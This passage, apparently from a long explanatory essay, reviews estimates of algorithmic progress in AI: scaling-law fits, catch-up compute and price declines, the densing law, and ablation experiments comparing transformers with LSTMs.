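Here k measures how much capability rises with training compute, and q measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k within families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, so differences in method could not affect it. They calculated q for the most capable models over time, leaving out distilled ones. The average k for Meta's first three generations of suitable Llama models was 0.168, and q for the most capable models rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

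| Family used to estimate k | k | Fall in compute per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2×–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1×–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7×–50× |

The central estimate averages results from three model families, which give different values of k. If extra compute improves models less, as the Llama 3.1 result suggests, better algorithms must explain more of the progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result than of the other two, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

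The estimate also depends on which models are followed over time. Following those with the highest q at each date, rather than the most capable ones, raises it to 9× a year. Including distilled models and Alibaba's Qwen family lowers it to about 5×.

The Epoch AI newsletter essay lists two more results from the same research. Ordinary least squares, the standard form of regression, gave 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×. Direct comparisons between models of similar capability gave 10×, but individual estimates ranged from 2× to 400×. These comparisons don't use k, so they depend heavily on which models happen to be close in capability. For methods that use k, a small change in its value is enough to explain the higher figures. If q rises by 0.297 a year, the result is 10× with k = 0.13 and 20× with k = 0.10.

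These figures are still lower than some estimates of catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier result. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this fall at 16× to 60× per year.

### An estimate from time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues obtained a lower figure, about 3.5× a year, from AI agents' time horizons on software tasks. They rearranged their equation for the time horizon's growth rate to find that of A:

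growth rate of A = (growth rate of time horizon ÷ γ) − growth rate of C

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. It was about 0.45 in tests of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, its natural logarithm rises by 1.19 a year. The logarithm of effective compute must then rise by 1.19 ÷ 0.45 = 2.6 a year, which means effective compute grows about 14× a year. If training compute grows 4× a year, A must grow about 3.5× a year.

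Unlike the older language-model fit, this measure includes at least some gains from post-training, and the time horizon is closer to economically useful work than the prediction of Wikipedia text. But the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 2× to 37× a year, because subtraction carries the errors in every term into the result. Using only two model families to estimate γ is also risky. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, whereas successive frontier models have grown in both parameters and data. The researchers corrected for this with the Chinchilla law and still found some sign that the benefit of compute levels off at the highest amounts of compute.

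### Compute and date rise together

Newer models usually have both better algorithms and more training compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In the extreme case, ln C for every model would fall on a single straight line in time. Researchers could then estimate only the total yearly improvement, because any value of b would fit the data equally well.

The next table shows how much this matters. It assumes that ln L falls by 0.15 a year while the compute of all models grows 5× a year.

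| Assumed b | Yearly fall in ln L due to compute | Yearly fall due to algorithms and data | Growth of A per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.048 | 0.102 | 30× |
| 0.05 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 4× |
| 0.07 | 0.113 | 0.037 | 1.7× |

Real data are more informative than this because developers release large and small models in the same year. Comparing them shows the effect of extra compute, provided they are equally good in other respects.

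### Developers differ in quality

That condition often fails when the models come from different developers. In the 2024 language-model fit, efficiency depends only on the date, which amounts to assuming that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that companies choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. A model's compute may therefore be correlated with the quality of its algorithms.

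The direction of the error depends on which developers use the most compute:

- If those with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit attributes part of their advantage to compute. The estimate of b is then too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low.
- If those with the best methods can lead with less compute, while weaker competitors try to make up the difference with larger training runs, extra compute looks less useful than it is. The estimate of b is then too low and the estimate of progress too high.

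Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper. In the simulation, the true growth rate of data efficiency was 45 per cent a year. The fit gave 16.5 per cent when the correlation between the quality of a developer's methods and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

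Experiments suggest that the 2024 estimate could be too high. When researchers train models with the same methods on different amounts of data, they find an exponent β of about 0.37. The fit to published models gave 0.04. The growth rate is the yearly coefficient divided by β, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the fit overstates the rate about ninefold. The doubling time would then be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, and A would grow only 1.1× a year, more slowly than chips improve.

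A ninefold correction is probably too large. The scaling law fitted to the experiments includes the minimum loss, L₀, but the preferred equation for published models omits it. In a law with L₀, only the loss above L₀ shrinks, so the exponent β and the yearly coefficient must both be larger to describe the same improvement. Their ratio changes much less than either one, so replacing β alone exaggerates the error. Whitfill also warns that the two values of β could differ for many reasons other than selection.

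Ho and colleagues had also noticed the gap, but attributed it instead to most of their models falling in a range of compute where scaling laws with quite different exponents look alike. They doubted that leaving out L₀ was responsible, because the exponents hardly changed when they included it. But that fit put L₀ at about zero for one of the Wikipedia collections, so it was a weak test of how a positive L₀ would affect the exponents.

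In Epoch AI's newsletter essay, one of the paper's authors agrees that the assumption of equal quality is clearly false and calls the objection potentially devastating. The essay still defends an estimate of several-fold annual progress, because different methods and comparisons of individual models support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, with about the same amount of training compute. The essay also reports that Whitfill found an error in the 2024 paper's code, but correcting it didn't change the numbers much.

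Nearly all the methods rely on published models that developers chose to build, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Estimating the effect of compute within a model family removes the bias from that part of the calculation, because the algorithms stay the same from one size to the next. But this approach relies on a handful of families, and comparisons over time still involve different developers.

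### One rate for every scale

All these fits assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues found that the Chinchilla law is a counterexample. Before 2022, developers followed an older law that led them to train models with too many parameters on too little text. Correcting this balance with the Chinchilla law reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2, but by a factor of 4 for PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022.

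When the saving grows with scale, part of the measured growth in A comes from the growth in C. A developer that trains a larger model without inventing anything new gets more out of its existing improvements, and this gain appears in the fit as algorithmic progress. In the experiments in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the rate also depends heavily on which older algorithm is the reference.

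The published data can't settle whether scaling exponents differ between designs or change over time. Ho and colleagues tried equations that allowed for either, and these predicted held-out results nearly as well as their preferred equation. The 2025 benchmark study lacked the data to test for such changes.

The constant rate of progress over time is also assumed for convenience. Erdil and Besiroglu made this assumption because they had too few models to estimate each year separately, and they warn against concluding that progress was steady. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by splitting their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 split showed a pronounced speed-up, but their sample was too small to rule out weaker changes.

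### Errors in compute and performance

For recent closed models, training compute is often uncertain by a factor of two or three. In an ordinary regression, random errors in compute make performance look less closely related to compute than it is, which lowers b and can raise the estimate of algorithmic progress. Fits within the Llama families largely avoid this problem because Meta publishes its training details.

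Errors can also come from uncounted compute. If a developer trains a model partly on text that a larger model wrote, the usual figure for training compute leaves out the larger model's compute, so the smaller model looks more efficient than it is. Ho and colleagues excluded the models they knew to be distilled, but developers often don't disclose distillation, and many recent models were trained partly on AI-written text. Post-training compute is also mostly unpublished, so fits that include gains from post-training may leave out some of the compute that produced them.

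Performance is hard to compare in the older language-model data. A year of algorithmic progress lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 10 per cent. In one test with a copy of a GPT-3 model, including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in a training set of the same size lowered perplexity on the Wikipedia benchmark from 8.27 to 5.59, as much as nearly four years of progress. Some of that gain probably came from training on text that closely resembled the test. Ho and colleagues expected few of their models to be affected. They also estimated that longer input passages may have reduced the loss each year by 10 to 60 per cent as much as algorithmic progress did. Whether that counts as a better algorithm or an easier test is partly a matter of definition.

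## The falling compute and price needed to match an earlier result

The training compute needed to match an earlier result fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year for image recognition in the 2010s, and by perhaps 16 to 20 a year for language models between 2023 and 2025. Researchers got these figures with a simpler method than the statistical fits. They choose a score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls.

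Suppose the first model to reach a score took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and two years later another model reached it with 10²³. The yearly rate is

(older compute ÷ newer compute)^(1 ÷ years) = 100^(1/2) = 10×

When there are more than two models, researchers fit a straight line to the logarithm of the minimum. The method doesn't need a scaling law, but it uses very few data points because it includes only models that set a new minimum.

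### Retraining image models to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown took AlexNet's accuracy as their target: its top five predictions included the right label for 79.1 per cent of the ImageNet test photographs. They retrained later networks, mostly from existing open-source code, and recorded how many passes over the training images each one needed to match AlexNet. They then calculated the training compute by multiplying the number of passes by the number of images in a pass and the FLOP per image.

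The table lists the networks that set a new minimum, with their savings relative to AlexNet.

| Network | Year | Saving from fewer passes | Saving in compute per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

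The compute needed to train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost of compute 11-fold over the same period. GoogLeNet used more compute per image than AlexNet, but it needed less in total because it reached the same accuracy after training on far fewer images.

The result depends on details of the training. The standard recipe cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) tenfold on the 31st pass, and many networks at first matched AlexNet on exactly that pass. Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate gradually instead, which often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four. AlexNet itself had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its creators had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold, though the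 yearly rate would have fallen only from 1.7× to 1.6×.

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach a higher accuracy on the same images fell at a similar rate, halving every 17 months. In machine translation, the compute needed to match an earlier result fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

The dollar cost of matching an earlier result can fall much faster than the compute required. In less than a year, entrants in the DawnBench contest cut the cost of training a network to the higher accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a 184-fold reduction. The savings came from better algorithms, fuller use of the chips and cheaper cloud computing.

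### Language models from 2023 to 2025

Retraining large language models in this way would cost too much, so Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used published results. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index averages ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For each score level, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model.

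| Score level | Models that reached it | Models that set a new minimum | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 6× |

The median is 16× a year. The "60×" in the title of Scher's analysis is a weighted average of the same rates on a logarithmic scale, rounded up from 57×. Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to the top three levels, which have only two points each. Without the 30,000× result, the weighted average would be about 25×, so the median is the better summary. Scher's overall guess, which also draws on other research, is 20× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

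The 30,000× result shows how the method can go wrong. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, in February 2025. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less estimated compute, but the field had not made that much progress in a week. In a more extreme case from the Epoch AI newsletter essay, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which would imply 240-million-fold (5¹²) progress per year.

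One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove Scher's result. The critic argued that their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the fall in the average was large for the removal of two models.

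The objection is partly right. Developers of the most efficient models often don't publish enough for outsiders to estimate their compute, so the measured fall often starts from a less efficient model. OpenAI's o1, for example, probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher's data had no estimate for it. Including it would have made the fall at that level less steep. The critic's and Scher's forecasts ended up fairly close. For the best-scoring efficient model in the data, the critic forecast that the compute needed would fall about 13× over the following year, and Scher forecast about 20×.

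Errors in the compute estimates are another problem, because the method selects the lowest figures and so tends to pick models whose compute was underestimated. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200× a year, until Scher corrected a couple of wrong entries.

Ho and colleagues used the same method for the direct comparisons that gave them 10× a year. They trusted that figure less than their main estimate of 6×, but Scher considers the main estimate weaker because it depends on only 12 models. Neither dataset is good enough to establish a precise rate.

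### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Comparing two models with about the same training compute gives a slower rate. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, took roughly 210,000 H100-hours to train, or about 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak FP16 speed.

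The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Converting that improvement into a rate of progress requires an estimate of how much compute the older methods would have needed for the same score. Epoch AI's essay makes this estimate from the scores of OpenAI's other non-reasoning models and finds a rate of 2× to 5× a year. Over five years, that compounds to a saving in compute of about 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

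A rough calculation gives the lower figure. GPT-3 scored 44 per cent on MMLU, and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent with roughly 100 times the compute. If gpt-oss-20b is about as good as GPT-4 on this test, the compute needed to reach that score fell by a factor of 100 in five years, or about 2.5× a year. But GPT-4 also had better methods than GPT-3, so making GPT-3 larger would have taken more than 100 times the compute to match GPT-4's score, and the true rate is probably higher.

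GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b used their training compute very differently. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token. Its training compute therefore implies that it was trained on about 14 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as GPT-3.

The comparison covers one pair of models and one test. It also favours gpt-oss-20b, which gets some of its advantage from reasoning at length before it answers. The training figure leaves out the compute used for that reasoning.

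### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

All these measurements concern catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match an earlier model's result. Frontier progress is the gain that better methods give a leading developer trying to reach a new result. The growth in effective compute of the best models depends on the rate of frontier progress.

Frontier progress is harder to observe, because usually nobody has tried to reach the new result with the old methods. Hernandez and Brown suggest that matching AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, by scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. A comparison that starts with AlphaGo leaves out that reduction in compute.

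Followers, however, have advantages over the leader. They know that the result is possible, they may have read how the leader achieved it, and they can train on the outputs of the leader's model, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3 per cent of BERT's training compute.

Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later a follower distils it into an equally good model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The measured catch-up rate is 33× a year, but the distillation doesn't reduce the compute the leader needs to build a model better than the first one.

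Whether to count distilled models depends on the purpose. Scher includes them because developers matching an earlier result can normally learn from existing models. Ho and colleagues leave them out of their main fit because they want to know how compute affects capability at the frontier.

The gap between the two kinds of progress may be very large. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the improvement in the best models to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold at the frontier over the period the paper covers. Algorithmic improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient. Over the same period, the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold. The 8,000-fold figure is a maximum and includes methods particular to one developer or model. The 7.5-fold figure excludes any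 advantage a leading developer keeps to itself, and the paper finds that developers can differ by up to 61-fold in efficiency.

Catch-up progress matters most for rules that apply only to training runs above a certain amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators would have to keep lowering such a threshold, and might eventually have to monitor clusters too small to track. It cites estimates of catch-up progress ranging from 3× to 60× a year. The compute needed for a given capability would fall 100-fold in 4.2 years at 3× a year, and in just over 13 months at 60×.

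### The price of running a model

The same method works for the price of using a finished model, which developers usually charge by the token. Epoch AI identified the cheapest model to reach each of several scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The table gives the slowest decline, the fastest and one in between.

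| Score to match | First price per million tokens | Last price in the data | Fitted fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU | $2.00 (March 2023) | $0.07 (October 2024) | 9× |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | $37.50 (March 2023) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 40× |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | $7.50 (May 2024) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 900× |

The 900× figure is based on four models released within seven months, so it is a poor guide to the price decline over a whole year. Even the 40× figure is partly a result of the fitting. The actual price fell 313-fold in 21 months, or 27× a year, but the fitted line falls faster because it starts above the first price and ends below the last.

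The price per token is also an incomplete measure of cost, because some models use many more tokens than others to answer the same question. Epoch AI left out reasoning models for this reason. For the models it kept, the total cost of running a benchmark fell about as fast as the price per token in most cases, although in one case the rates were 200× and 400× a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a much slower decline of 5× to 10× a year. They multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used, so they could include reasoning models. Their prices run from April 2024 to October 2025 and come from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. For GPQA Diamond, they had 138 prices for 93 models. They attribute their lower result to counting tokens, including many more models, and missing the first years of the market, when prices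 may have fallen unusually fast.

They then tried to isolate the part of the decline that came from better algorithms:

1. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Prices for these models fell 5× to 10× a year. With all models included, the decline was only about half as fast.
2. They repeated the calculation for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company can sell access to such a model, so competition should already keep its price close to the cost of running it. A further fall in price then probably reflects lower costs rather than lower profits.
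3. They divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware price-performance.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the remaining decline for GPQA Diamond as 3.22× a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54× to 6.75×, after allowing about 1.3× for hardware. Multiplying the two factors implies that open-weight prices fell a little over 4× a year. Competition therefore explains part of the faster decline among all models. Between scores of 40 and 60 per cent, for instance, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while that of open-weight models did not.

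The second step is the weakest. Companies that host open-weight models can also lower prices by accepting smaller profits, or by selling at a loss to win customers, and the calculation would count these price cuts as better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the estimate but warns that it covers few open models, over a short period, on only two benchmarks.

The rate also depends heavily on the score. Across all models, the price of the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31× a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7×. Still, the average cost of running benchmarks stayed the same or rose, because developers kept releasing larger models that use more tokens. Running some models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, now costs thousands of dollars.

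Prices follow a different trend when the score isn't held fixed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into price bands and found that token prices in the cheapest band halved every 1.1 years, a 1.9× fall per year. In the most expensive band they fell only about 1.2× a year, and release date explained almost none of the variation in price. But a model that becomes much cheaper moves into another band, which hides some of the decline. Du's figures describe what companies charge for each class of product and can't measure algorithmic progress.

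### The densing law

Smaller models are one reason for the falling price. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how much capability developers fit into each parameter. They named their finding the densing law by analogy with Moore's law, which concerns the number of transistors per unit of chip area.

Xiao and colleagues first trained a series of small reference models and fitted curves that predict benchmark scores from the number of parameters. They could then estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match any other model. A model's capability density is

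density = parameters the reference model would need ÷ parameters the model has

If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. Across 29 open-weight models, the highest density had doubled about every 3.3 months since early 2023, or grown 12× a year. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports that an update published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 51 models and put the doubling time at 3.5 months, or 11× a year.

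A developer can raise a model's density without making training more efficient, by training a small model on far more text. The largest model in Meta's first Llama generation had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the two perform equally well, density has risen eightfold while training compute has risen by a third.

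Distillation also affects the two measures differently. It can save a great deal of training compute, but Xiao and colleagues found that models made by distillation or pruning (removing the less important parts of a network) usually had a lower density than the originals. Of the compressed models they examined, only Google's Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its original. They suspect that developers had not trained the others for long enough.

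The densing law doesn't hold for every kind of ability. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on obscure facts, such as the year in which a little-known institution opened. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and earlier research suggests that each parameter can hold only about two to four bits of factual knowledge. Among 100 open-weight models, newer ones answered hardly more of the questions correctly than older ones of the same size. The improvement over time was a tenth of what the law predicts and could have been zero. Developers have therefore learned to fit more reasoning skill into each parameter, but not noticeably more facts.

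### Why running costs don't measure training efficiency

The 3× a year from *The Price of Progress* is close to the 2024 estimate for training compute, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the two figures as agreeing. Hernandez and Brown found similar rates for image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 15 months for running a network and every 16 months for training one. With language models, though, developers have much more freedom to trade training compute against the compute needed to run the model.

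Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes, however much text it was trained on. Developers who expect many users can therefore train a smaller model on more text. gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b needs only about 7 billion FLOP per token to run, compared with 350 billion for GPT-3, a nearly 50-fold reduction. Software that serves more users at once on the same chip also lowers running costs without affecting training.

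A model that took less compute to train can cost more to run if it reasons at length. Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but used about seven times as many tokens on the Intelligence Index. Scher estimated that running the whole index cost $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

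## Experiments that retrain models with and without an improvement

Researchers can measure how much a method contributes by training the same model with and without it and comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss. Comparing published models can't isolate this contribution because they differ in too many other ways. In small retraining experiments, most improvements to language models cut the compute needed by less than half. The transformer is the main exception. Its advantage over the older type of network was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, and it appears to keep growing with scale. If so, some of the gain that other studies attribute to new algorithms comes from increases in training compute.

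The transformer figures are from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the years up to 2023. Their November 2026 revision lowered their own total.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and modern components, then swapped in older components one by one. They tried several learning rates for each variant, since a badly chosen rate could make an old component look worse than it is. The table gives the saving in compute at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant reached. A transformer needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach that loss.

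| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05× |

Normalisation, such as RMSNorm or LayerNorm, rescales the numbers that pass through a network, which keeps training stable. The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the parameters. Position encoding gives the network the order of the tokens. An activation is a simple function that the network applies between matrix multiplications.

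Multiplying these gains overstates what they achieve together. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older components into one "retro" transformer, the separate results implied that it would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They suspect that an old component works worse in a modern network than it did alongside others from its own time. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a factor of 2.7, which makes the mismatch smaller.

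They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate tokens to one another directly, and can process them in parallel. In the revised paper, the transformer's total advantage at a loss of 5.3 is 7.9-fold. They did not test three other changes, for which published estimates are about 2× for mixture of experts (sending each token through only part of the network), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives a 76-fold gain. The estimate from Ho and colleagues is 290 times larger.

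### Two curves with different slopes

To see whether scale could explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. Every model learned from the same collection of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. By the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, the transformer runs took between about 6 × 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The fitted scaling laws were

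LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

where 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C:

LSTM compute = (39.7 ÷ 86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067)

Dividing by C gives the transformer's gain, roughly 0.0000094 × C^0.388, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain 2.4 times larger. The gain changes with scale because C would cancel out only if the exponents 0.093 and 0.067 were equal.

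| Compute used by the transformer (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6× |
| 10¹⁷ | 37× |
| 10¹⁹ | 220× |
| 10²¹ | 1,300× |
| 10²³ | 7,900× |

Only the first two rows are within the range of the experiments.

Most of the other improvements had little effect on the slope. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, and changing the optimiser also made little difference. But a small gap in the exponents adds up over many orders of magnitude. The combined gain from these components rises from 1.33× in the experiments to 2.6× in the extrapolation to 2023, even though the paper classes them as independent of scale.

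### Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP

The second improvement whose benefit grows with scale is the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data. The earlier rule, from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, called for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text when compute increased tenfold. The Chinchilla law calls for a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. The further a developer scales up by the old rule, the more oversized the model becomes relative to its training text.

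Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct, worked out the loss that the old rule would produce with a given amount of compute, and then found how much compute the new rule would need to match it. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and 9× at 2 × 10²³.

The original paper estimated a combined gain of 21,400-fold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, its assumed budget for 2025. The transformer and the rebalancing accounted for 91 per cent of this on a logarithmic scale, which means they multiplied the gain by nearly 9,000 together, and all the other changes by about 2.5. For 2012 to 2023, the combined gain was 6,930-fold, or 2.23× a year.

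The revision puts the 2023 total at 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year, at a compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. This is the product of 352× from the transformer, 3.7× from the rebalancing and 2.6× from the remaining components. The two large changes still account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' figure is now 6.5 times higher. Better data, better tokenisation or many small unmeasured improvements might explain the difference.

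The totals depend on extending the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment to reach the 2023 budget, and six to reach the 2025 one. Even the 2025 budget is far below the frontier, as Grok 4 used about 2,500 times as much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, holding the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the 2023 total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year over 11 years. The two large changes accounted for most of the total throughout that range, so there is better evidence that they dominate than there is for any particular total.

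The LSTM curve is probably the weakest part. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but almost nobody has studied how to scale LSTMs. Better settings for the larger LSTMs could reduce the difference in slope, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that such settings may exist. They tested one alternative, a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the single-layer version at every size.

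A constant factor of 2 for mixture of experts also looks too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a post announcing the original paper, cites a comparison at equal compute that found gains of 3× to 6×, depending on what fraction of the network each token uses. According to the commenter, other studies underestimate the gain because they train both kinds of model on the same amount of text, while a mixture of experts needs several times more text per active parameter to perform best. A larger factor would raise the total and further increase the share from scale-dependent improvements.

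Every model was trained on the same text, so the experiments also do not measure progress from better data. They cover only pretraining, so they leave out progress from later stages of training.

### Algorithmic progress that comes from compute

When the gain from an improvement grows with scale, training larger models raises A even without new inventions. In the fitted curves, the transformer's gain over an LSTM is proportional to C^0.388. If compute grows 5× a year, A measured against an LSTM grows about 1.9× a year (5^0.388).

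Scale could account for a large part of the usual estimate. If A grows 3× a year relative to an LSTM and a factor of 1.9 comes from scale, new methods contribute only 1.6×. Their share of the growth in effective compute then drops from 41 per cent to about 18 per cent. This is an illustration, not a correction to the statistical fits, which compare models of many designs and have no single reference method.

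Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of reference matters by imagining a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models rises 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but the same models stay at 2× compared with ordinary transformers (by the paper's assumption).

Holding compute fixed gives a slower rate. On the original paper's curves, a developer limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP would have gained 155-fold rather than 21,400-fold. Forethought spreads both gains over 2017 to 2025, which gives doubling times of about 13 months for the smaller gain and 7 months for the larger. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the original paper, spreads the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58× a year, a doubling time of 18 months. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the revised paper finds a gain of about 20-fold, which is less than Moore's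 law would provide in ten years.

Compute and the transformer produced the difference jointly, so any division of credit between them is arbitrary. Without the transformer, the same money would have bought much worse models, but the transformer would have been a useful but modest improvement if that money had not been spent. If training budgets stopped growing, the measured growth of A would probably slow as well.

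How much it would slow is uncertain, because the estimate depends on two large changes. One commenter on the paper's announcement argued that progress through software alone would be slow, because the other changes had mattered little. Another replied that nobody can know what effect a third discovery would have, since 91 per cent of the gain came from just two.

### Sorting advances by the compute they need

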